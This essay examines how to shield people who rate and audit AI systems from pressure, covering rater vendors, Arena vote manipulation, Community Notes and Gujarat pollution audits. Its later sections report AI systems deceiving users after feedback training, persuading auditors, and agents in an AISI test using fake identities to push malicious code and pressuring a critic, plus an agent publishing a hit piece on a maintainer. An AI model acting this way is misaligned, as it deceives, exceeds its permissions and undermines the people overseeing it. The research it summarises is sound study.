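The person running the check should announce how many items get a second rating and how disagreements affect a rater, but keep the selected items secret. Otherwise raters will take care only with those items. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues recommend a similar approach for benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare AI models. They would keep the questions private but publish what the test measures and the evidence that it measures this. The SAT, an American university admissions test, already works this way. Truong and colleagues warn that a private company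 that runs a secret test while selling services to developers may shape the test to suit its clients. The same danger applies to a labour vendor that re-rates its own raters' work.

### The methods compared

In the last column, "proposal" means that the method's known uses are outside the evaluation of AI systems.

| Method | What it protects against | What outsiders can still check | Main cost | Use in judging AI systems |
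|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garbled reports | Punishment for one recorded complaint | The share of evaluators who complained | Less precision; useless for one auditor | Proposal; tested on harassment surveys |
| Receipt-free ballots | Bribes that depend on proof of a vote | The count | Needs a private channel | Proposal; designed for elections |
| Fake credentials | Threats, including demands for a login | The count | Needs private registration and time alone; weak for small panels | Proposal; designed for elections |
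| MACI | Bribes that depend on proof of a vote | The count | The coordinator can read every vote | Proposal; used in Ethereum funding votes |
| Pseudonyms with public records | Approaches from people who can't identify the evaluator | Patterns in each alias's verdicts | Long records help to unmask evaluators; hides conflicts of interest | In use on Community Notes, where some notes are AI-written |
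| Sealed verdicts | Pressure after sealing | That nobody changed a verdict | No protection before sealing | Proposal |
| Delayed naming | Bribes and threats that lose force with time | Each evaluator's record, eventually | Bad evaluators stay in place longer | Proposal; used for central bank transcripts |
| Names held by a regulator | Pressure from the developer and the public | Published totals | Outsiders must trust the regulator | Proposal |
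| Blind re-rating | Exposure to the public, since the check needs no names | How often evaluators agree | Repeated work; misses shared bias and rare bribes | Partly in use; reviewers check contract raters' work |

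## People who rate AI outputs

Aliases, sealed verdicts and delayed naming hide evaluators from people who rely on published information. They do little to protect paid raters from the vendors that hire them, because a vendor can log every choice a rater makes and stop sending her work the same day. Volunteers who vote on public rankings, by contrast, are known to few people. This makes them hard to bribe individually, but one person can easily pose as hundreds of them.

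### What the vendor knows and the public doesn't

According to The Next Web's coverage of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, roughly 50,000 people had access to the company's human feedback platforms during the eleven months when its bioweapon filters were off there. They averaged about 2,700 exchanges each, though some probably did far more than others.

Outside vendors vetted these people. Anthropic admits that many of the vendors couldn't have screened out even the less capable people who might want help with chemical or biological weapons, and that such a person could probably have got a job testing the models for weaknesses. Those vendors would presumably also have missed someone paid by a competitor to skew ratings. Anthropic later searched the conversations for harmful biology and found no clearly concerning misuse, but that search can't show whether anyone skewed the ratings.

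The developer also receives the raters' choices and can ask the vendor to remove anyone whose work it dislikes. If a vendor removed everyone who marked down answers from the developer's model, no outsider would have the records needed to notice.

### How a quality score punishes honest ratings

A vendor can catch raters who click at random by checking how often they agree with others, or by mixing in test questions whose answers it has decided in advance. Both checks work well when an answer is plainly right or wrong. If a chatbot's answer to 17 × 6 is 112, careful raters will agree that it is wrong.

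On a question of taste or politics, the fixed answer may be only the client's opinion, and an agreement score rewards a rater for guessing what her colleagues will choose. Suppose Amara, a contract rater, agrees with other raters 75% of the time on four-fifths of her items. The remaining fifth concern politics in her own region, where she knows that the answer most raters like is wrong. If she rates those items honestly, she agrees with 30% of her colleagues. If she picks the popular answer, she agrees with 70%. Her overall score is then:

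- Rating honestly: 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 30% = 66%
- Picking the popular answer: 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 70% = 74%

If the vendor drops anyone who scores below 70% over 400 checked items, Amara has about a 95% chance of losing the work if she answers honestly and about a 3% chance if she follows the crowd. She can work out which to choose from her score, without anyone telling her. If she follows the crowd, the developer loses her knowledge on the items where it was most useful.

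Careful raters can disagree a great deal. For *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) recruited four computer science students who were interested in the subject, gave them unlimited time and let them ask for clarification. The students compared AI models' answers to open questions, such as how to improve the education system, on reasoning, writing style and other qualities. On a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the highest of their 20 scores was 0.27, and five were below zero. A vendor that filtered these students by agreement would have rejected honest work. Four students are a small sample, but they had more time and encouragement than most paid raters get.

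Zhao and colleagues think comparing each person's overall ranking of the models may work better, because people who disagree about single answers tend to agree more about which model is better. They also suggest asking for written reasons, which should discourage careless choices. Reasons would also help Amara defend an unpopular rating, if someone at the vendor has time to read them.

Amara's contract makes the score harder to resist. Confidentiality terms like those common in data work stop her from asking an outside specialist whether the expected answer is reasonable, or telling a journalist that the instructions favour the client's product. They may also stop her from showing her work to another vendor, so being good at the job doesn't make it much easier to leave. If the vendor can end her work without giving a reason, she can't find out whether she lost the job because of an unpopular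 rating.

Raters can also favour a client without being pressured. Some firms sell training data to developers and also rank the developers' models, possibly using the same raters for both. Bansal and Maini (2024), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, simulated this using GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of two such firms' raters. They trained one copy of a third model on GPT-4o's answers and another on Claude's, then had GPT-4o and Claude each judge the two copies on 805 prompts. GPT-4o split almost evenly, but Claude chose the copy trained on its own answers 61% of the time. Even if that copy was slightly better, this wouldn't explain why the two judges differed by about 12 percentage points. Human raters may behave differently. Bansal and Maini recommend separating the firms that help to train models from those that rank them, and making rankers disclose their financial ties to developers.

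### The dispute over Google's raters

The 2025 layoffs at GlobalLogic show how hard it is for outsiders to tell why a vendor has dropped someone. Goreja (2025), citing a WIRED investigation, reports that many of the workers who rated Google's AI products believed the company was punishing them for raising concerns about pay, job security and conditions. They had also tried to form a union, according to *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise* (Outlook Business). One rater, Andrew Lauzon, learned by email in mid-August that he had lost his job. "I was just cut off," he said (HR Grapevine, 2025). When he asked why, he was told only that there was a "ramp-down on the project".

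Google told WIRED that the raters worked for GlobalLogic and its subcontractors, and that these companies were responsible for the raters' employment and working conditions. GlobalLogic declined to comment. The client decides how much rating it buys and the vendor decides who loses work as a result, so each can say the other is responsible.

At least two former raters complained to the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that protects workers' right to organise, according to *GlobalLogic Cuts Over 200 AI Raters on Google Projects*, Particle.news' summary of WIRED's report. The summary also describes internal documents about using data the raters had produced to automate their job. Automation would give GlobalLogic a reason unrelated to complaints to cut staff, but a company with such a reason can still start with the people who complained.

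Personnel records could help show whether a vendor dismisses raters for complaining. Suppose a vendor dismisses 200 of its 2,000 raters, and 20 of the 2,000 had complained openly. If complaints played no part in the dismissals, about two of those 20 should lose their jobs. Eight or more would lose their jobs by chance less than once in 1,000 times. The vendor could still reply that most of the complainers happened to work on a project that ended, and only its own records would show whether that was true.

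### How many votes it takes to move a model

On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, visitors don't learn which two models they have compared until they have voted, which makes their votes hard to buy. A developer would have to find a visitor, wait for its own model to come up, and trust the visitor to recognise it. It would be easier for the developer to cast the votes itself, and several groups of researchers have measured how many votes it would need.

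Zhao and colleagues took about 55,000 past votes and altered a tenth of them. When they replaced those votes with random ones, like those bored visitors might cast, two of the three models they tracked moved by five places. Altering the votes to favour a tracked model raised it by at least four places. These models were fairly easy to move because together they appeared in fewer than 10% of contests. Nobody knows what share of real visitors are bored or dishonest, but the researchers showed that software could vote on the live site. In October 2024 they submitted 100 automated prompts and got past its bot detection, voting "tie" to avoid distorting the ranking.

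For *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), Huang, Nasr and colleagues worked with Chatbot Arena's developers and ran simulations based on 1.7 million real votes. Moving a leading model by one place usually took fewer than 1,000 dishonest votes, and lifting the fifth-placed model to the top took about 3,100. Because each model rarely comes up, a manipulator who voted only on that model would have to go through some 206,000 contests to cast that many votes, or about 66 per vote. The site can look for this pattern. When the paper appeared, Chatbot Arena knew of no attempt to manipulate its ranking.

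A manipulator may not need dishonest votes. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) used about 100,000 past votes to test ways of changing a ranking. They raised some models by up to 15 places by adding contests in languages those models handled well, and every added vote could have been sincere. Adding copies of other models to the ranking produced equally large gains, and combining the two methods raised models by as many as 45 places.

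Extra models can change the order of existing ones because Arena's scoring method behaves like a *Borda count*, an election rule that gives a candidate one point for each rival that a voter ranks below it. Suppose 60 voters prefer model B to model A, and 40 prefer A to B. B wins by 60 points to 40. Someone then enters model C. The 40 voters who prefer A rank C between A and B, while the 60 who prefer B rank C last. The points are now:

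- A: 40 × 2 + 60 × 1 = 140
- B: 60 × 2 + 40 × 0 = 120

A now wins, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

Rankings with more votes are harder to manipulate, but only in proportion to the number of votes. In Fleisig and colleagues' data, fewer than 2,000 manipulated votes out of 100,000 could raise a model two or three places. Arena's main text ranking has more than 5 million votes, so a similar rise there might take about 100,000 manipulated votes. The researchers didn't test this on the live ranking, for ethical reasons.

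Even without manipulation, first place can depend on very few votes. Researchers at MIT and IBM found that removing two of 57,477 votes put a different model on top, according to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*. They had searched for the two most influential votes, so removing two at random would rarely change the leader, and the top models were probably almost tied. Changing the leader on MT-bench, which uses 80 prepared questions and expert raters, required removing many more votes, 92 of 3,355 (2.7%).

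### The price of knowing who votes

A manipulator has to pay for accounts, for each contest he enters, and for a tool that recognises the model he wants to promote. Huang and colleagues put the cost of the tool at $440, which would be nearly the whole bill on a site with no defences. If the site limited each account to 50 contests, he would need 4,120 accounts for the 206,000 contests in their example. At an assumed $1 each, the accounts would raise the total about tenfold. If the site also discounted repeated prompts, he would have to prepare a new one for each contest, at about $2.20 each, and the bill would exceed $450,000.

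Some of these defences require the site to know more about its voters:

| Defence | What the site has to know | Effect on a manipulator | Cost to honest voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login through an email, phone or social media account | A link to a real account | He has to obtain many accounts | Less privacy, which may change what people ask |
| Limits on each account | Which contests share an account | He needs more accounts | Heavy users reach the limit |
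| Comparison with typical votes | Each voter's record | He has to imitate ordinary tastes | Unusual tastes look suspicious |
| A test for bots at every vote | Nothing about identity | He pays for every vote | Annoyance |
| Discounting repeated prompts | Nothing about identity | He has to prepare new prompts | Common questions count for less |

Comparing each voter with typical voters has the same fault as Amara's agreement score, since it treats unusual judgement as a sign of bad faith. An accurate public ranking also helps a manipulator evade this check. He can vote as the ranking predicts in contests that don't involve his model, to make his record look normal. Huang and colleagues found that this defeated the check. The site could catch him by publishing a slightly false ranking and looking for voters who followed its errors, but honest readers would see the false ranking too.

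A login identifies voters to the site but not to the public, so it is one of the less harmful ways to check identity. The site still becomes a target, because its records link people to their votes and to whatever they typed. A login also cannot stop a rich developer from hiring real people to vote, or enthusiasts from asking sincere questions in the one language where their favourite model excels. To address the second problem, Fleisig and colleagues propose giving each group of similar prompts equal weight in the scoring. They also tested a rule that gives less weight to wins by weak models. Under that rule, the largest gain from adding extra models fell from 15 places to eight, although the average gain rose slightly.

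When Huang and colleagues published their paper in early 2025, Arena already limited how often people could vote and looked for malicious users, and it was adding logins and another bot test. Since then, Arena has published more about its scoring than about its voters. It makes its ranking code and a fraction of its data public so that anyone can audit the results, according to its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026). The policy doesn't explain how Arena verifies voters, and Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists no measures against vote fraud between May and October 2026. Arena may have a good reason not to publish its detection rules, since manipulators could use them to avoid being caught.

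The changelog does show Arena correcting for the habits of honest voters. In May 2026 it began to count votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into side-by-side comparisons. These voters tended to favour the answer on the left and models from the same developer as the one they had been talking to, so Arena adjusted the scores to correct for both tendencies. In June it launched a ranking of AI agents that uses votes and users' actions, such as whether they download a file or repeat a request. A manipulator could fake those actions too, but would have to imitate a whole working session.

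Developers can also gain an advantage before the public ranking begins. Arena lets them test several variants of an unreleased model privately, and a developer that tests ten equally good variants will probably find one that looks better by luck. When critics raised this in 2025, Arena's operator, LMArena, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the bias disappears quickly as new votes arrive. Arena now marks such a model's score as preliminary until the model has received enough votes after its release. But it can list a model after as few as 1,000 votes, and 100 dishonest votes would then be a tenth of the total.

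### Famous experts and contributors with aliases

Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI answers about politics and breaking news, avoids the problem of unknown voters by using only named experts. In *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI*, the company argues that people who have spent decades building a public reputation are harder to capture or pressure because they want to protect it, but offers no data to support this.

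The argument is plausible in one respect, since a former minister or well-known journalist probably doesn't need the next rating task to pay the rent, whereas many contract raters do. But that protection comes from having other income, and it would work just as well if the expert were anonymous.

Reputation is a less certain safeguard because it depends on what the expert's audience wants. An authority on the Middle East may have readers, donors or government contacts who would punish a fair answer. Figure skating judges remained biased even when they were named, while the federations that chose them liked the bias. The trials of signed peer review also suggest that naming evaluators deters some people from taking part. A scholar with family in an authoritarian country might refuse to rate answers about its government, even if she knows more about it than anyone else on the panel.

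An expert's reputation also can't suffer for a bad rating if nobody can trace it to her. Forum AI emphasises that its panel is visible, but it doesn't say whether it publishes each expert's scores. If readers see only the panel's combined result, an expert who gives way to pressure on one question risks very little. The company also describes its panel as a source of training signal that could improve AI models. If it sells that signal to the developers whose models it evaluates, it has the conflict of interest that Bansal and Maini warn about.

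Contributors to Community Notes, X's fact-checking feature, write notes and rate one another's. X hides their names but lets anyone download each rating and the code used to decide which notes appear. Contributors need an account with a verified phone number to join, so X knows something about who they are. When the programme began in 2021, they used their ordinary Twitter usernames. Twitter introduced aliases later that year, after finding that many contributors, especially women and Black contributors, preferred them.

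The code looks for notes that people with different outlooks both find helpful. It estimates each note's general helpfulness separately from its slant, meaning how far its ratings depend on the rater's outlook. In a simplified version, each rater has an outlook of +1 or −1:

rating = helpfulness + outlook × slant

Suppose 900 contributors with an outlook of +1 rate a note as helpful, which counts as 1, and 100 with an outlook of −1 rate it as unhelpful, which counts as 0. The simple average is 0.9. To match both groups' ratings, helpfulness plus slant must equal 1 and helpfulness minus slant must equal 0, so the note's helpfulness is 0.5. Another 9,000 helpful ratings from contributors with an outlook of +1 wouldn't raise it.

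A note needs support from both sides, so flooding the system with votes from one side achieves little. A manipulator needs accounts with a record of agreeing with the other side, which takes time to build. Blocking a note is easier than promoting one, because the manipulator only has to undermine support from one side.

The evidence that outsiders can check Community Notes is stronger than the evidence that aliases make its contributors fairer. In *Birds of a Feather Don't Fact-Check Each Other* (2022), Allen, Martel and Rand found that contributors were more likely to judge a note unhelpful if its author had opposing politics. The study covered the programme's first months, before it introduced aliases, so it can't show whether aliases helped.

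In 2025 X began to let AI systems write notes too. These notes appear only if enough human contributors with different outlooks find them helpful, so the contributors now rate AI outputs. Unlike contract raters, they leave a public record, and anyone can check whether an alias favours notes from one AI writer. But X might be the only one able to tell that the person behind the alias works for that AI writer's developer. X belongs to the same company as the Grok models, so if Grok competed with other AI systems to write notes, the organisation that knew the raters' identities would have a stake in their ratings. An AI writer could also learn from the published ratings what pleases contributors.

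### Publishing each rater's labels

Many datasets of human ratings keep only one label for each item, usually the majority's. If 60 of 100 raters call a chatbot's reply safe and 40 call it harmful, the dataset records it as safe. If those 40 include nearly all the raters from one country, the developer ought to know, but can't tell from the label.

Some researchers now publish each rater's labels, with a code in place of the name. DICES, a dataset Google researchers released in 2023, contains individual judgements of whether chatbot conversations are safe, and details such as each rater's gender, age group and ethnicity. PRISM, released in 2024, records which chatbot answers each of 1,500 people in 75 countries preferred. Researchers can use such data to study how opinions differ between groups, which they couldn't do if the raters' labels were merged into one.

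Individual labels also help separate careless raters from unusual ones. If Arena published a code for each voter, researchers could check whether the two votes that decided first place in the MIT and IBM study came from one visitor, and whether that visitor seemed to choose at random in other votes.

The same details can identify a rater. PRISM has an average of 20 participants per country. Dividing them by two genders and five age groups would leave an average of two people in each combination, and many combinations would have only one because participants aren't spread evenly. Someone who knew that a particular woman in her sixties from a small country had taken part might be able to find her code and read everything she rated. This could put her in danger if she had judged answers about her own government.

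For contract raters, the vendor usually knows all this already. Publication lets others see it too, such as a future employer that wants compliant raters or a client that wants to know who keeps giving its model low ratings. Whoever publishes the data can limit the risk by grouping countries into regions, giving each rater a different code in every dataset, or sharing the full data only with researchers who agree not to identify anyone. But grouping countries hides differences between them, changing codes stops outsiders from tracking a careless rater across datasets, and restricting access excludes some people who might have found a problem. Arena uses automated tools to remove personal information before it shares data, but such tools catch phone numbers more reliably than stories that reveal who told them.

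Detailed records could also protect a rater like Amara by showing that she disagrees with her colleagues almost only about her own region's politics, a pattern that carelessness wouldn't explain. Her vendor probably has those records already, but a single agreement score doesn't show the pattern.

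## Pressure from the AI system being judged

An AI system can distort its evaluators' verdicts even if nobody wants it to, whereas bribes and threats come from someone who wants a particular verdict. Training can reward a model for winning approval it doesn't deserve. During a test, a model can persuade an evaluator to abandon a correct verdict. An *agent*, an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser, can deceive or attack someone who obstructs it.

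### Training that rewards approval

Training on people's ratings rewards an answer that only looks good to the rater as much as one that is good. If raters miss a mistake, the training rewards the model for hiding it.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took a small model that already had safety training and trained it further on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, played by other language models. In one setting, a user asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed, which the user couldn't see. Users tended to mark the chatbot down for admitting the error, so it learned to tell them the booking had succeeded.

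In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation such as taking drugs. Only 2% of the users would reward the chatbot for encouraging them to give in. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from how they described themselves and encouraged them, while giving the others appropriate advice.

Training on user approval favours a chatbot that can tell users apart and give each the response they approve of. Suppose 98 of 100 users approve only of sound advice and the other two approve only of encouragement. A chatbot that gives everyone sound advice gets 98 approvals, one that encourages everyone gets two, and one that gives each group the response it approves of gets all 100.

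The remedies that Williams and colleagues tried only partly worked. Adding standard safety examples to training did little to stop the harmful advice, but it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Removing conversations that a second model flagged as harmful stopped the chatbot lying about bookings, but it then learned to talk users out of travelling. When only 2% of users were exploitable, the trained model scored about the same as the original on public tests for flattery and toxic language, so an auditor who relied on those tests would have missed the problem.

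These experiments are from 2024, and the researchers chose settings where they expected trouble. No human user took part. Williams and colleagues think paid raters are harder to exploit than users, because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer and so can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. Such tricks do exist. In an experiment by Wen and colleagues, which Williams and colleagues cite, training on human ratings led models to mislead the raters about factual and coding questions.

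Raters who chat with the model are more exposed to pressure from it, because their messages can reveal their profession, country or politics. Many contract raters chat with models all day.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that people felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. If human raters reward answers that seem informative, training would favour a confident falsehood as readily as a fact. This is only an inference, because the researchers didn't train any model on these reactions.

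### Talking an evaluator round

Hackenburg and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether AI systems persuade people better than skilled humans do. Their four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with either an AI model or a human persuader without being told which, and then rated it again. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

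The human persuaders had strong incentives. The best could win £1,000, and the debaters, who included four world champions, had about eight hours of paid preparation. The AI models still shifted opinions by about 13 points more than the control chat did, further than any group of humans:

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
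| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

When the debaters were coached with the AI that had beaten them, the gap narrowed but didn't close. The AI lost its whole lead over them only when the researchers made it write at human length and speed. Under these limits it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 37 normally. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were hardly more likely to suspect a partner of lying when more of its claims were false.

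In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with the control chat, talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence.

When the researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Later fading would do little to protect an audit panel's verdict, which may decide a release within days.

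An auditor should have some advantages over these participants. She has evidence to examine, and whether a safeguard works has a clearer answer than most policy questions. The models in the experiments were also told to persuade, which a model under audit normally wouldn't be. Hackenburg and colleagues mention auditors as possible targets but didn't test any. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) concludes that researchers have acknowledged the danger to human overseers but not yet studied it systematically.

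Some auditors are AI models, and an exploratory experiment by a single author suggests that they can give in to pressure too. Strange Loop Canon's *Who Audits the Auditors?* describes 150 simulated audits. In each, one model defended a decision that its evidence didn't quite justify, such as approving a product despite poor results for one group of customers. A second model audited the decision and gave a private first verdict. In most versions, the first model could then reply before the auditor gave its final verdict.

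In 12% of cases, the auditor first objected to the decision, then approved it after the first model replied without new evidence. The auditor often kept its objection as a caveat, but the caveat no longer blocked approval. Reminding the auditor to stay independent and not to accept a polished explanation in place of evidence cut the rate to 4%. The auditor never wrongly approved a decision when the first model couldn't reply, but there were only 25 such cases. If the true rate were 12% even without a reply, there would still be about a 4% chance of seeing no wrong approvals in 25 cases.

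The experiment also can't show how often a reply helps, because approval was wrong by design in every case. Real auditors sometimes misunderstand a system, and an explanation can correct them.

### Agents that targeted reviewers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered in July 2026 that agents it was testing had acted against real people. It had run two cybersecurity challenges 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

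In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, using fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. He was judging the agent's work rather than the agent itself, but the agent stood to gain from his approval, as an AI system does from a rater's.

A student named Sinan Can Demir had warned the maintainer publicly. Two accounts then argued with him, and he didn't know that the agent was running both. He began to doubt his conclusion, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), which relays Reuters' reporting. He tested the code safely and confirmed that he was right.

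AISI had made this behaviour possible by deliberately giving the agents internet access and switching off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, or specifically told them not to. Some of AISI's prompts contained a mistake that led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules, but agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

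It is less clear whether the agent believed the people it contacted were real. In its written reasoning, it judged that the code-sharing site GitHub was real, but it seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the test, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. AISI's technical report, as quoted by the programmer Willison (2026), says it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty" in its own assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

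Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by one agent, so they can't show how common such behaviour is. Levy and colleagues report that AISI has since built a test for this behaviour using a simulated internet, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra showed a similar tendency to deceive.

An earlier case involved retaliation against a reviewer. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the charting software matplotlib, rejected code from an account that appeared to belong to an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports that the agent's website then carried an article that named him and accused him of "gatekeeping". An apology followed.

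Shambaugh gives his account in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The agent's operator came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment. He denied ordering the article or reading it before it appeared, but admitted that he supervised the agent very little and had told it to answer comments without asking him. The agent's configuration file included the instruction "Don't stand down", though he said he didn't know when that line had appeared. He left the agent running for six days after the article was published.

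Outsiders cannot check the operator's story because the only available records of the agent's activity are its public actions on GitHub. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an AI.

Uncertainty about whether an agent acted on its own could help someone intimidate an evaluator. A developer's employee could direct an agent to attack an auditor who had criticized the company's system, then blame the software. Shambaugh argues that the agent's degree of autonomy matters little to its targets, since personal attacks are now easy to produce and hard to trace either way.

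### Which protections carry over

Hiding a rater's identity from the model should limit its ability to tailor answers to her. In the example of 100 users, a model that can't tell them apart does best by giving everyone sound advice. This is an inference, because Williams and colleagues didn't compare raters the model could identify with raters it couldn't. Hiding identities also doesn't help with mistakes most raters miss.

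A rater's name can be public and still be hidden from the model. The developer can remove names and personal details from what the model sees, and give each rater prompts that someone else wrote. This is harder with an agent that can search the web, since it may find anything the public can, including an auditor's past verdicts and the arguments that have changed her mind.

A secret ballot does little against persuasion, because an evaluator who has been persuaded that an unsafe model is safe will vote to pass it even in private. Secrecy should do more against retaliation. MJ Rathbun's article could name Shambaugh because his name was on the rejection, and an agent with a list of reviewers, like the one leaked from OpenReview, could publish an article about each of them.

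Garbled reports may also protect people less when retaliation is very easy, because an attacker may target everyone whose recorded verdict is "unsafe", including those who gave in to pressure to report "safe".

Adding judges helps only if the same argument doesn't persuade them all. Suppose a model's misleading explanation has a 20% chance of persuading each of five auditors. If their reactions are independent, it persuades at least three of them about 6% of the time. If they all react alike, it persuades the whole panel 20% of the time, the same as with a single auditor. Hackenburg and colleagues tested individuals, not panels, but found the AI more persuasive than human persuaders in 45 of 49 subgroups. Choosing auditors of different ages and politics may therefore not make their reactions independent.

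Controlling what each auditor hears, and when, would probably help more. Auditors could examine the evidence separately and seal a first verdict before any of them reads the model's explanation. Strange Loop Canon suggests that an auditor who objected that something was unproven shouldn't approve the model until she receives evidence for it or explains why it no longer matters. It concedes that this rule is strict, since a new argument about old facts can be a good reason to change one's mind. Publishing both verdicts and the exchange that came between them would let outsiders judge her reason for any change without knowing her name.

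An auditor could also limit the length of the model's explanations. In the persuasion experiments, making the AI write at human length and speed removed about 4 of its roughly 14 points of influence. The remaining influence, about 10 points, would still be a problem, and a strict limit might cut out evidence the auditor needs.

Panels that accept outside comments have to know whether the comments come from different people. The two people who seemed to disagree with Demir were actually one agent. Checking commenters' identities would make it harder for one agent to pose as several people, but might also discourage some honest critics. Demir settled the question by running the code himself. An auditor who can run her own tests can check claims in a similar way, but one who has to rely on the model's description of its safeguards can only assess the argument.

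## Money, access and law: what makes an auditor able to refuse

An auditor who runs her own tests may find that a model is unsafe and still be unable to risk saying so. Hiding her name doesn't protect her from a developer that chose and pays her. Whether she can refuse the developer's demands depends on who assigns and pays her, who controls her access to the models, and what the law lets a displeased client do to her.

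### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from a two-year experiment on factory audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Since 1996, the state had required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the plant's pollution, and sent the results to the plant and the state regulator.

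The system already had several safeguards. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Still, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants outside the reform paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements they reported.

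The study covered 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
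4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of these false readings were just below it, where they looked believable. Under the new system, such false reports fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the improvement held when the researchers compared each firm's audits under the two systems, so the reform changed how auditors behaved and didn't just replace dishonest ones.

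About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. Truthful audits would have reduced pollution less if nobody had acted on them.

Increasing government inspections had a weaker effect. Duflo and colleagues' report to one of the study's funders, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), gives early results from a second experiment that raised inspections from about two a year to four. Inspectors cited more plants for violations, but pollution didn't fall significantly. The researchers suggest that an inspection was still several steps away from a penalty.

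### What the experiment can't separate

The researchers introduced the audit reform as a package, so they can't say how much each part contributed, but they explain why the parts probably need one another. A plant that can't choose its auditor can still secretly pay her for a false reading unless someone repeats her measurements. If plants can choose, a reputation for leniency brings an auditor more business, which weakens the incentive to be accurate that repeated measurements create. And if the fixed fee doesn't cover the cost of the measurements, an honest auditor loses money.

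Higher pay may also have helped by itself, since an auditor earning well above the market price has more to lose from being struck off. The accuracy bonus seems to have improved reports further in the second year, but the evidence isn't experimental, because every auditor in the new system became eligible for the bonus at the same time.

The researchers raised the money for the central fund themselves, so the experiment can't show how plants would have reacted to a compulsory levy, or whether they would have lobbied to control the fund they were paying for.

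Gujarat's regulator later adopted part of the package. Its 2015 guidelines require random assignment of auditors, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* reports that the regulator also acted on the recommendation to pay auditors a predetermined fee. Neither change by itself provides a second check on an auditor's readings, and the experiment never tested the two changes without such a check.

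### What would carry over to AI audits

An auditor can lose money by giving an honest "fail" even when nobody offers a bribe or makes a threat. Suppose Lindqvist's firm earns $1 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep it as a client for five more years. If a "fail" raises the chance of losing the client immediately from 10% to 60%, it costs the firm $2.5 million in expected revenue. Random assignment removes this cost, because when an outside body assigns every audit at random for a fixed fee, the verdict has no effect on the firm's next job.

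Measurements of an AI system are harder to repeat. A second engineer can sample the same chimney ten days later, but a developer may have changed its model by then. Some tests, such as counting how often a model gives dangerous instructions, are easy to repeat on a saved copy. But whether a company's safeguards are adequate is a matter of judgement, and two careful auditors may disagree. Paying them to agree could penalise an honest minority view, as the agreement score penalised Amara, the contract rater.

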